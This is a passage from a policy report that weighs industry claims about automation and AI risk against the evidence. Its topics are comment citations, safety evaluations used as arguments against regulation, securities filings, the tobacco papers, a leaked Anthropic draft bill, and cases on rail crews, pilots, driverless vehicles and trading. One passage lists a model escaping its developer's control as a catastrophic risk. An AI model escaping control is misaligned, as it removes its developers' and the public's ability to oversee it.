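| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | (2.84) |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

A single firm's comment of average length contained about four citations, and a trade group's contained between six and seven. The model estimates that trade groups cited legal sources 3.33 times as often as single firms, but firms rarely cited them at all. A typical firm cites a law or case about once in every twelve comments, and a typical trade group about once in every three or four.

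Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which firms write from experience and their associations argue in the legal terms that agencies use. That seems right, since an association that cites statutes and precedents is also preparing for a lawsuit. But legal citations concern what an agency may do and don't show how dangerous the technology is. Trade groups did no better than the firms that fund them on research, where evidence of danger would appear.

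The study also tested the fear that industry overwhelms regulators with technical material. It found little support for this in the comments, since firms cited fewer sources of every type than any other kind of organisation. Tran and colleagues note that this fits badly with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy. They classify firms and trade groups as "issue advocates", who argue for one option, and civil society organisations as "honest brokers", who widen the choice. The citation counts are not enough to support these labels, because the researchers did not examine how commenters used their sources. An advocacy group that cites forty sources may have picked only those that agree with it.

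A count of citations also gives a score of zero to a firm that describes its own unpublished test results in detail, although those results may be the most useful thing in the file. More than half of the citations were to websites, and the researchers did not look at what those websites contained. The study does not measure influence either, though it mentions Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

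Only 7 of the 443 research works that trade groups cited (1.6 percent) came from the group itself, compared with 15.6 percent for firms and 40.3 percent for universities. This low share is probably not reassuring, because the researchers counted a citation as a self-citation only if an author belonged to the organisation that sent the comment. If an association cited a study by one of its members, that counted as independent research. To find out whether associations rely on their members' science, a reader would have to trace the funding of all 443 works.

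### Safety research as an argument against rules

Counting sources also can't show whether an argument uses good research for a doubtful purpose. Yew and Judge (2025) accuse AI companies of doing this in *Anti-Regulatory AI*. They mostly quote individual firms, but their examples include the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM. In 2024 the alliance asked California to write exceptions for open-source models throughout SB 1047.

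Yew and Judge use legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. As an example of avoidance, they cite Google's 2021 response to the draft EU AI Act, which would have given regulators direct access to training datasets. Google asked the EU to prioritize privacy techniques such as federated learning, which trains a model on data that never leaves users' devices, and said that a company using them could not easily provide that access. Federated learning does protect privacy, but it would also have kept regulators from accessing the training data directly.

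Their account of how companies change the law has three steps, all involving safety tests. First, companies describe the tests as rigorous. Anthropic, for example, has written that its evaluations give "strong evidence" of what a model can do. This makes promises to add safeguards once a model crosses a test threshold look like adequate protection. Second, the companies say that the science of testing is young, so a law would be premature and governments should pay for research instead. Third, the research, some of which the companies fund, adds to the prestige of the tests, which makes the voluntary promises look better still.

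Both descriptions can be true. If a tester gets a model to produce a working cyberattack, that is strong evidence that the model can do so. If the tester fails, the model may be incapable, or the tester may not have tried hard enough. The tests are therefore more reliable at finding a danger than at ruling one out. But a company that adds safeguards only after a model crosses a threshold relies on the tests to rule out danger in every model below it, and the science is immature for that purpose.

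Yew and Judge do not argue that the techniques protect no one, and they describe a function without attributing motives. Their evidence consists of quotations they selected as illustrations. They don't show that any legislator dropped a bill because of this argument, or how often companies that call the science young also oppose rules. A listener can still ask anyone who calls a rule premature what result would make it timely and who is working to get that result. If the person can't answer, the same reason could be used to oppose the rule indefinitely.

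### Statements that carry a penalty

An association risks little by telling Congress that a technology is safe, but a public company takes more of a risk when it describes the technology's dangers to investors. American public companies must list their most significant risks in an annual report, Form 10-K, filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. False or incomplete filings can lead to fines, shareholder lawsuits and even criminal charges.

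Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 of these filings from over 7,000 companies for *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025). The share of companies that listed AI among their risks rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not as part of their business.

The researchers then read the 2024 risk statements of 50 companies, including ten of the largest technology firms, such as Alphabet and Meta. On average, a filing contained eleven sentences about legal risks and eight about competition, but only five about harms to society, such as fraud, bias or unreliable systems. None mentioned job losses from AI, environmental damage, or dangerous model capabilities.

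The law explains much of this, because it requires companies to disclose only risks to themselves and their investors. The threat of a penalty therefore leads companies to disclose harms that would reach shareholders. A 10-K that doesn't mention job losses is not evidence that the company expects none, just as an association's promise of new jobs is not evidence that the association expects them.

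Shareholders may also sue over a risk that a company left out, but hardly anyone sues because a risk failed to materialise. The law protects forecasts in annual reports if the company includes meaningful warnings with them. So companies warn about almost everything, in general terms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found a great deal of this boilerplate. It is about as informative as the warnings from the trade association in the earlier example, which warned about safe and unsafe technologies equally often. Specific passages are more informative. For example, Cognizant, a technology services company, wrote that testing new AI applications for security, accuracy and bias takes large and complex investments that could reduce its profits.

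The biggest technology firms tended to attribute the danger to misuse by others. Meta warned that it might lack "insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" who use its AI. This is close to the lobbying claim that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The firms may well believe that claim, since they make a similar one in documents where false statements can be punished, though Meta's wording is so vague that it would be hard to prove false.

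A prospectus for a first public sale of shares has to meet a stricter standard. Buyers can sue over an important false statement or omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them, and the protection for forecasts does not apply. Anthropic came under this standard when it issued its prospectus in 2026. Until then it had described the dangers of AI mostly in essays, policy documents and letters to legislators, where a mistake carried no comparable liability. Comparing statements on the same point is revealing. If a company tells legislators that its tests would catch a dangerous model but warns investors that its tests might miss one, the warning is the statement it expects to defend in court.

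### The tobacco papers

Filings are still written for readers outside the company. The fullest record of what an industry wrote without expecting outside readers comes from tobacco.

In December 1953, after researchers had produced tumours in mice with tobacco tar, the heads of the largest American cigarette makers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired a public relations firm. On 4 January 1954 they published an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. Associations of tobacco growers and warehousemen also signed it. The signers accepted "an interest in people's health as a basic responsibility", said they believed their products were not injurious to health, and promised to pay for research through a new joint committee. In 1958 the companies set up a lobbying association, the Tobacco Institute.

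The tobacco companies' internal papers make the Frank Statement look less like a responsible industry's answer to an early scientific scare. In February 1953, before the statement appeared, Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for his employer and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 the general counsel of another maker, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a memo that "nicotine is addictive", and in 1969 an official there wrote that "Doubt is our product". In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

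The US government sued the tobacco industry in 1999 under an anti-racketeering law. In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that the companies and their joint organizations had conspired for decades to deceive the public about disease, addiction and "light" cigarettes. She wrote that the companies had sold their product "with zeal, with deception, with a single-minded focus on their financial success". An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

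The associations made the deception easier to sustain. If one company had admitted that smoking causes cancer, plaintiffs would have quoted it against all the others, so each had a reason to stop the rest from admitting it. In 1997 Liggett, the smallest of the major cigarette makers and short of money, broke the agreement. It settled with a group of states, admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and handed over internal documents.

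The industry disclosed almost none of this willingly. A paralegal secretly copied thousands of pages from Brown & Williamson, and they reached journalists and academics in 1994. A lawsuit by the state of Minnesota and the industry's 1998 settlement with the states made millions more public. Companies whose products hurt nobody rarely face such lawsuits, so their files stay closed.

The tobacco papers prove that a reasonable-sounding joint statement can be false and that the people who sign it can know this, but they don't show how common such deception is. Lawsuits and leaks may be more likely to open the files of associations that deceive the public. Suppose that 10 of 100 associations do so, and that the files of 6 of those 10 and 2 of the 90 honest ones eventually become public. Outsiders would see eight sets of papers, six of them damning, and might conclude that three quarters of associations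 lie when only a tenth do. They would also miss the four deceivers whose files never opened. Lawyers add a further bias when they pick the worst pages as exhibits.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft shows what a firm with a public reputation for favouring strict rules asked for when it expected only a few congressional offices to read the request. It comes from one company and concerns what the law should be, whereas the tobacco memos recorded what their writers believed about a danger.

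*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would register with the department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. AI companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The draft would also preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws.

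Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was, and could forestall stronger regulation later. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". The draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal institute LawAI expected evaluators to compete to offer the least demanding check at the lowest price.

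The point about evaluators is strong. A firm that can choose among unlicensed checkers, and pays the one it chooses, has a good deal of control over the checking even if no fee depends on the result. The draft's thresholds mirror California's AI laws but serve a different purpose. SB 53, the main California law, uses similar figures to define the catastrophes that developers must plan for and report on. The draft uses them to set the point at which the government may act, and also requires the danger to be imminent. This can make the power to intervene far too narrow, even if similar thresholds work well for a duty to plan.

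Anthropic first defended the text. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson told Politico that it reflected a policy framework the company had published in June, and called its contents "sensible policies". Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, then said that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company would like in law. The company conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

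In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that nobody circulates an ideal bill. He objected that the opening text anchors the negotiation, so a company that starts with weak terms should expect to end with weaker ones. That is a fair point about bargaining. But lobbying drafts seldom leak, and somebody had a reason to leak this one. Without the drafts that other companies send to Congress, nobody can say whether it was unusually weak.

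According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei said on 7 December that his staff had gone beyond what they were supposed to do, that the process had involved mistakes, and that he had not read the draft. The draft is therefore a poor guide to his views, but the congressional offices that received it had no way of knowing that and would have read it as the company's position.

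## How regulators have judged industry claims about automation

A federal agency must publish its reasons for a rule and may have to defend them in court, whereas a congressional office can use or discard a lobbyist's draft without explaining why. The agency's published reasons show which industry claims about automation officials accepted, and on what evidence.

### The duty to give reasons

The leading case on this duty concerned automatic car restraints. In 1977 the US government ordered carmakers to fit restraints that work without any action by the occupant, which meant either airbags or seat belts that close on their own. The carmakers planned to use the belts in about 99 percent of new cars, mostly in a version that owners could detach. In 1981 the highway safety agency NHTSA, by then under President Reagan, cancelled the requirement, arguing that people would detach the belts and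 the rule might save few lives, and insurers sued.

In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had unlawfully cancelled a rule requiring automatic seatbelts or airbags in new cars. Even if the belts were the problem, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags, which it had not done. The Court observed that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost". It held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts connect to its choice, whether it is making or repealing a rule.

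Four justices, in a partial dissent by William Rehnquist, added that a new administration is a perfectly reasonable basis for reweighing costs and benefits, provided the agency stays within the law and its evidence. So an agency may reverse itself on the same evidence if it explains why. In the decades since, several agencies that deal with automation have done so.

### One-person train crews

In July 2013 a parked train of crude oil, which a lone engineer had secured for the night, rolled into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and derailed. The fires killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety in the United States, asked an advisory group of railroads, unions and others whether crew size affects safety. The group met five times and could not agree. In March 2016 the FRA proposed requiring two people on most trains. It admitted that it had no reliable statistics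 on whether one-person crews were more or less safe.

The Association of American Railroads (AAR), which represents the big freight railroads and Amtrak, replied that one-person crews already ran safely and that staffing was a matter for bargaining with unions. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Staffing* (2019) lists the AAR's evidence, including two studies that the AAR had paid the consultancy Oliver Wyman for. One concluded that single-person crews appeared as safe as larger ones, if not safer, and the other presented Europe's railways as a model. The AAR also submitted a risk assessment by another consultancy, ICF, which found almost no difference in accident rates between one-person and larger crews where positive train control was fully working. That system automatically brakes a train before certain collisions and derailments.

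None of this could show from American experience whether one-person crews were less safe, because the FRA did not record how many miles they travelled. Five accidents would be alarming over one million miles but reassuring over fifty million. The statement that there was "no evidence that one-person crews are less safe" therefore meant that nobody could tell whether they were. In 2016 the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates accidents, had recommended recording how many crew members were in the controlling cab at the time of an accident, which would have partly remedied the problem.

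In May 2019 the FRA withdrew its proposal, although about 1,545 of the nearly 1,600 comments had supported some kind of staffing rule and about 39 had opposed it. The administrator, Ron Batory, said the industry's information outweighed the anecdotes in the supporting comments, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*. The agency also said its parent department preferred removing barriers and issuing voluntary guidance, "rather than regulations that could stifle innovation".

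The FRA then declared that its decision not to regulate overrode state laws on crew size, which it counted in nine states. But data too thin to justify requiring a second person were also too thin to justify forbidding a state to require one. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit threw out the withdrawal, partly for this reason and partly because readers of the 2016 proposal could not have foreseen a ban on state laws. An AAR spokesperson complained in FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA’s actions on train crew size* that the judges had rejected "robust data".

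The FRA proposed a crew rule again in 2022, under President Biden, and finished it in April 2024. More than 98.5 percent of about 13,500 comments supported it. The rule requires two-person crews by default. A large railroad that wants to use a one-person crew must submit a risk assessment and show that the operation would be at least as safe as one with a two-person crew. Smaller railroads face lighter conditions.

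The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) cites freight trains that now approach three miles long and a rise in accidents caused by human factors, from 0.95 per million train miles in 2013 to 1.34 in 2022. The accident figure is weak evidence for the rule. Every main-line train of the largest railroads already had at least two people aboard, so crews of two or more must account for most of the increase, and that increase can't show that one person would do worse. The FRA also reread research reports it had set aside in 2019 and gave them more weight.

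The agency's better argument came from the tasks a second person performs. Somebody has to set handbrakes along a train stopped on a slope, uncouple cars so an ambulance can get through a blocked crossing, and notice if the engineer collapses. The agency identified eight safety functions of a conductor that positive train control does not perform. A lone engineer clearly can't be at both ends of a train, but judging how often that matters requires an accident rate.

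AAR (2024) said the crew-size rule had "no proven connection to rail safety". Statistics had proven neither that connection nor the association's own case for smaller crews.

The two sides also disagreed about cost. The FRA's high estimate in 2016 was $27.7 million over ten years, and its 2024 estimate was $6.6 million. It now counted no extra wages, because the large railroads already employed two people per train. The AAR answered that the main cost was the wages its members would otherwise have saved. Both positions have a difficulty, because the rule can cost the large railroads wage savings or prevent accidents on their lines only if some of them would otherwise have switched to one person per train.

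Two associations and six railroads sued. On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). Judge Robin Rosenbaum wrote that the law does not require agencies to wait for "gold-standard quantitative data". Because serious rail accidents are rare, an agency that needed statistical certainty would have to wait for several to happen before it could regulate. She also noted that wages for second crew members made up only $2.01 million of the 2016 cost estimate, and that the final rule lets railroads use one person if they can show it is safe. The railroads called that test nearly impossible to pass but offered no support for the claim.

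The judges also pointed out that the AAR had contradicted itself. It argued that the rule was void because the FRA had taken longer than the twelve months Congress allows, but in an earlier case, where it favored the rule, it had told another court that lateness was no reason to strike a rule down.

Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented. Citing *State Farm*, she argued that the FRA had never connected longer trains or human error to the number of people aboard, had not properly explained why it had reversed its 2019 position, and had ignored labour costs. Her first point is hard to answer if an agency needs evidence about outcomes, but the majority held that reasoning about tasks, supported by research and railway workers' first-hand accounts, was enough.

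The FRA gave the industry some of what it wanted before the industry lost in court. The American Short Line and Regional Railroad Association, which represents about 600 small railroads, surveyed its members and reported that about 420 ran some kind of one-person operation, while the FRA had identified seven. The survey's definition was probably broad, since several members described an engineer on the locomotive with a colleague following by road. The association estimated that 114 of the 420 carried hazardous goods that the proposal would have barred them from carrying. It also reported that 83 used locomotives without an alerter, a device that stops the train if the engineer stops responding, and that each alerter would cost about $20,000 to fit.

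In the final rule, the FRA dropped the absolute ban on hazardous goods, let small railroads start one-person operations without approval if they carried no such goods, and gave existing operations two years to install alerters. It also exempted existing one-person commuter services in Utah and Denver, whose operators had pointed out that the FRA had already approved their emergency plans.

The two-person crew rule still stood in late 2026, and the Trump administration had chosen to defend it. A Justice Department lawyer argued for it beside the union's counsel in June 2025, according to SMART-TD's *SMART TD stands with FRA in defense of two person crew rule* (2025). After the ruling, the locomotive engineers' union, BLET, thanked the president by name. The two associations told reporters that they were considering their options.

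### Machines that inspect the track

The AAR did better on a related request. Federal rules require a person to visually inspect busy main lines twice a week. Railroads also mount instruments on cars in ordinary trains to check whether the rails are level, aligned and the right distance apart. The association argues that these systems measure the track under the weight of a train, find faults that an inspector would miss by eye, and make some walking and driving inspections unnecessary. Its main evidence came from trials that the FRA had allowed on its members' lines since 2018.

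The track workers' union replied that such systems measure only the track's geometry and don't find a cracked joint bar, a rotten tie or a blocked drain. Both sides are right, so the dispute is about how long the faults these systems miss can wait for an inspector. Running the machines more often doesn't shorten that wait. If inspections are evenly spaced, such a fault waits on average just under two days with two inspections a week, three and a half days with one a week, and more than a week with two a month.

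In 2022, under Biden, the FRA refused to let the railroad BNSF extend its reduced-inspection programme to more track. A federal appeals court set the refusal aside the next year because the agency had not explained it adequately. The railroad benefited from the *State Farm* precedent, which insurers had won in 1983.

In 2025 the AAR asked for an industry-wide waiver to cut visual inspections to twice a month, which would have dropped about 80 of some 104 inspections a year. That December, under Trump, the FRA let the AAR's members cut them to once a week, dropping 52. The agency had more data from the trials than it had on crew size, though railroads had collected nearly all of the trial data.

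### One pilot in cruise

Airliners on long flights carry a third and sometimes a fourth pilot, so that two can always be at the controls while the others rest. Aircraft manufacturers, mainly Airbus but also the business-jet maker Dassault, proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other slept. The manufacturers argued that cruise is the quiet part of a flight, and that newer cockpits can monitor the pilot for signs of incapacity, handle some emergencies automatically, and wake the other pilot when needed.

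The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) put the burden of proof on advocates of flying with one pilot in cruise. It commissioned a research consortium led by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR to test whether this would be as safe as having two. The results were published in 2025, and EASA concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety with current cockpits. The researchers identified specific problems, including a pilot falling ill or dozing off, the loss of a second person to catch mistakes, and toilet breaks. They also pointed to sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows sudden waking, which would affect a resting pilot called back for an emergency.

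Pilots' unions had already made most of these points. The European Cockpit Association ran a campaign called "One Means None", and the international pilots' federation holds that two qualified pilots should be on the flight deck throughout. The unions have an interest in opposing the plan, which would cut the number of pilots on a long flight. They could also cite the Germanwings crash of 2015, in which a co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard.

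The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, has been more cautious than the manufacturers and would accept smaller crews only if they were equally safe. Smaller crews would save an airline money on salaries, but it would lose passengers if the public disliked the idea or an aircraft crashed. A manufacturer hoping to sell a cockpit that costs less to run is less directly exposed to that loss.

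EASA made no rule permitting one pilot in cruise, but it left open the possibility for cockpits with better technology. The research did not quantify any added danger from the practice, and EASA did not need such a figure to withhold permission. American law still requires at least two pilots on scheduled airliners.

### Driverless cars and trucks

American regulators of driverless cars started from the opposite presumption. In *A Vision for Safety* (2017), NHTSA invited developers to publish "voluntary safety self-assessments" covering twelve subjects, such as how the vehicle detects objects and what it does when something fails. The guidance came "with no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism". Companies and their coalition, now called the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, had urged the government not to write detailed standards for a technology that was still changing.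 They argued, usually citing the 94 percent figure, that the technology would prevent the crashes people cause.

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her, because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The operator in the driver's seat was watching a video on her phone. The investigators concluded that the operator's inattention caused the crash and that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators contributed to it.

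In its November 2019 report on the Uber crash, the National Transportation Safety Board also criticised the regulators. Only sixteen developers had published a safety self-assessment by then, and NHTSA had no process for judging them. Uber published its own more than seven months after the crash. The board recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and evaluate them. Jennifer Homendy, then a board member, said the agency had put the advancement of technology ahead of saving lives.

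NHTSA never made the assessments compulsory. In June 2021, under Biden, it instead ordered developers of driverless systems and makers of cars with advanced driver assistance to report crashes, and to report serious ones within a day. NHTSA has enforced the order with penalties. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about twenty feet after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports. It paid $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA in 2024, and later admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report.

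Carmakers' lobbyists called the crash reporting burdensome. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced looser rules. These gave companies five days to report serious crashes, set a $1,000 damage minimum for reporting minor crashes involving driverless cars, and stopped requiring reports when a car with driver assistance only needed a tow. NHTSA said the changes removed duplication. Some of the reports were probably of little use, but agencies also use crash databases to find patterns in events that look minor individually.

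The reports have the same defect as the FRA's figures, because the order does not require companies to disclose how far their vehicles have driven. Waymo's researchers voluntarily filled that gap by combining the company's crash reports with its own mileage. They found that over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. That is much stronger evidence than anything the industry had offered in 2017. The reporting order, which industry lobbyists had resisted, made the evidence more credible because anyone could compare the crashes in Waymo's study with those it had reported under threat of penalty.

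When a truck breaks down on a highway, its driver has ten minutes to set out warning triangles or flares behind it, but a driverless truck has nobody to do this. In January 2023 Waymo and a competitor, Aurora, asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration for permission to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The law allows an exemption if it would probably keep safety at an equivalent level. In December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the agency refused, saying the companies had not met that standard and the exemption would cover an undefined number of operators. Aurora sued. In October 2025 the agency granted a waiver for the beacons. By then Aurora had begun running driverless trucks in Texas, but this new evidence came from only a handful of vehicles over a few months.

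NHTSA also planned three proposals for 2026 to revise standards that assume a human driver, covering gear selection, windscreen wiping and defrosting, and lights. The proposals respond to a reasonable, long-standing industry complaint. A car without a driver has little need for a wiper that keeps the driver's view clear, and removing that requirement makes nobody less safe. The proposals do not address whether the car can drive.

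### Trading algorithms

In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated selling helped send share and futures prices down and back up within about half an hour. In 2012 faulty software at the stockbroker Knight Capital lost the firm more than $400 million in 45 minutes. In November 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets, proposed Regulation Automated Trading. It would have required many firms that trade by algorithm to register with the CFTC, test their programs, and set limits that block runaway orders. They would also have had to keep their source code available for the CFTC and the Justice Department to inspect without a subpoena.

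The Futures Industry Association, whose members include brokers, exchanges and trading firms, said that the industry already used such limits, that one set of detailed requirements would not suit different kinds of firms, and that the source code provision endangered trade secrets. The last objection was the most persuasive, because a trading firm's code is most of what it owns and a leak from a government computer could destroy its business.

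The CFTC softened its proposal in November 2016. It would look at code only with a subpoena or a special order approved by the commissioners, and the rule would cover only firms trading an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day. The association still opposed it. J. Christopher Giancarlo, the commissioner who had objected most strongly to the code provision, became chairman under Trump, and the proposal went no further. In June 2020, under his successor Heath Tarbert, the commission formally withdrew it.

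In December 2020 the CFTC adopted three short principles by three votes to two. Exchanges must have rules to prevent and limit disruption from electronic trading, must put every electronic order through risk controls before it trades, and must tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions. The principles apply only to exchanges, and each exchange decides what controls are reasonable, subject to the CFTC's oversight. This is a form of co-regulation, in which industry runs the rules and a public authority supervises them.

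The replacement principles have merits, since an exchange sees all the orders in its market and can stop them. But exchanges earn fees on every trade, and their largest customers are the firms whose algorithms they are supposed to restrain. The dissenting commissioners objected that the principles required little that exchanges were not already doing. That would not be a flaw if the Futures Industry Association was right that existing controls were good enough, but the commission had not independently tested that claim. The principles were still in force in 2026.

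### Factory robots

The Robotic Industries Association published the first American safety standard for industrial robots, R15.06, in 1986, and regulators never wrote a competing one. The association's successor, the Association for Advancing Automation, issued the latest revision in 2025. The standard tells manufacturers and installers how to assess a robot's risks, how to guard it, and how fast it may move while a person is working within its reach. The association holds that robots take over dangerous work, and that the engineers who build and use them are best placed to write the technical rules.

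The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, says on its website that it has no specific standard for robots. It enforces general rules on guarding machines and cutting their power during repairs. It can also enforce employers' general legal duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure someone. To rely on that duty, an inspector has to show that the industry recognises the hazard, and the association's standard, R15.06, is good evidence of that. Employers aren't legally bound to follow the standard, but they have trouble justifying a decision not to.

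OSHA also signed an alliance with the association in 2017 to produce guidance and training. The agency relies on the association partly because its own capacity is limited. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a standard. The association has revised R15.06 several times since 1986, while a federal rule issued that year would probably still be in force.

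The safety results look tolerable. Larry Layne, a researcher at the government's occupational safety institute, counted 41 deaths involving robots in American workplaces between 1992 and 2017, many of them during maintenance. That is fewer than two a year, though he had to search death records by keyword and may have missed some. The people who write the standard have a strong reason to get it right, because their own firms install the machines. The association's claims about jobs don't warrant the same confidence, because no such check exists for them.

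### What moved the officials

Political scientists have tried to measure how much comments influence rules. In Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Tran and colleagues add that agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record that will survive a lawsuit while keeping their freedom to decide, which is the behaviour *State Farm* rewards.

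The crew rule fits this finding well. The FRA answered the AAR at length and conceded little, and the court later relied on those answers to reject the AAR's claim that the agency had ignored its objections. But the remaining third doesn't measure commenters' success, because a change that accompanies a citation may have had another cause. A study of issued rules also leaves out cases where no rule is issued, the outcome an association most wants, such as the 2019 withdrawal on train crews and the 2020 withdrawal on trading.

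Officials mostly changed rules in response to concrete facts about a particular operation. The short-line railroads supplied a count of locomotives and a price, and got a two-year grace period. Trading firms explained what would happen if their code leaked, and the commission narrowed the provision within a year. General claims that a technology was safe, or that a rule would stifle innovation, persuaded officials who already leaned that way. A survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, which Tran and colleagues also cite, found that they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations.

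The burden of proof mattered more than either. EASA and the FRA in 2019 both had too little experience of smaller crews to calculate a risk. EASA required advocates of smaller crews to show equivalent safety, so the lack of evidence counted against them, whereas it counted in their favour at the FRA, which required itself to show a danger. The FRA's 2024 rule moved the burden to the large railroads. The AAR complained that nobody could meet it, but its objection was really to who now had to produce the data. In 2024 the trucking agency at first refused to allow two companies' beacons, although the idea was plausible, because the law puts the burden on the applicant.

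Neither the facts nor the burden explains all the reversals. Between 2016 and 2024, the FRA proposed a train crew rule, withdrew it and then issued one, with the same six research reports and no usable accident rate throughout. The presidency changed hands before each reversal. The CFTC abandoned its trading rule after the party that had opposed the rule gained control, without any study showing that the danger had passed. The beacon decision was reversed within ten months on little new evidence. On track inspection, the new administration was also friendlier to the railroads, but it had results from several years of trials and gave the railroads less than they asked for.

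The administration that took office in 2025 kept the crew rule, although the industry still wanted it reversed and the data behind it were no better than before. The administration did not base its defence of the rule on any new safety finding. Rail unions badly wanted the rule, and both parties were courting their members, which probably explains much of the decision.

An official's agreement is therefore poor confirmation of an association's claim when the record has not changed. In April 2024, the AAR said publicly that the FRA had abandoned a similar rule in 2019 after failing to find evidence for it. The FRA had weighed AAR-funded studies in making that decision, and a federal court had thrown the decision out before the AAR cited it.

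## Industry forecasts of costs and jobs compared with outcomes

After a rule or machine is introduced, people can count what it cost or how many jobs it eliminated, but few do. Agencies gain little from checking their old estimates, and an association has no reason to publicise a forecast that failed. Most existing checks concern the cost of environmental and workplace rules.

### What rules cost

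Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared the predicted direct costs of 28 rules with later assessments of actual compliance costs. The prediction was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3. In their 1999 working paper, which covered 25 rules, they counted a prediction as accurate if the outcome fell within 25 percent of it or inside its stated margin of error.

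The predictions came from the agencies that wrote the rules. The three economists left out industry forecasts because they expected firms to exaggerate, so their result is not evidence that industry associations exaggerate.

Part of the error came from unforeseen technology. Makers of PVC plastic met a 1974 limit on vinyl chloride at 20 to 25 percent of the predicted cost, helped by a new process that came to market within a year. When regulators limited the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, they expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers found other solutions and destroyed three.

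But many rules cost less than predicted because they also achieved less. Coke-oven operators spent far less than predicted on a 1976 workplace standard, mainly because many did not fully comply. Estimates of the cost per unit of pollution removed by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the workplace regulator OSHA were too low about as often as they were too high. The agencies did consistently overestimate this cost for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, but the sample may contain too many of those rules because economists like to study them.

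Industry can raise an agency's cost estimate without making a forecast of its own, because agencies get much of their cost data from the firms they regulate, often through a trade association. Firms also complain when an agency's estimate is too low, while nobody has much reason to complain when it is too high, so Harrington and colleagues expect agencies to correct the low estimates and leave the high ones. Some of industry's own overestimates are probably honest, since an engineer estimating the cost of a rule that may never pass will quote equipment already on the market instead of spending months looking for something cheaper.

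### The utilities and acid rain

The electric utilities' forecast about acid rain can be checked more directly. In September 1989 Edward Addison, the president of the Southern Company, testified for the Edison Electric Institute, the association of investor-owned utilities, to a House subcommittee considering a bill to cut sulphur dioxide from power plants. According to Weiss and Kong, in *Fool Me Twice, Shame on Me*, he said the bill's acid rain provisions could cost ratepayers $5.5 billion a year until 2000 and $7.1 billion a year in the following decade.

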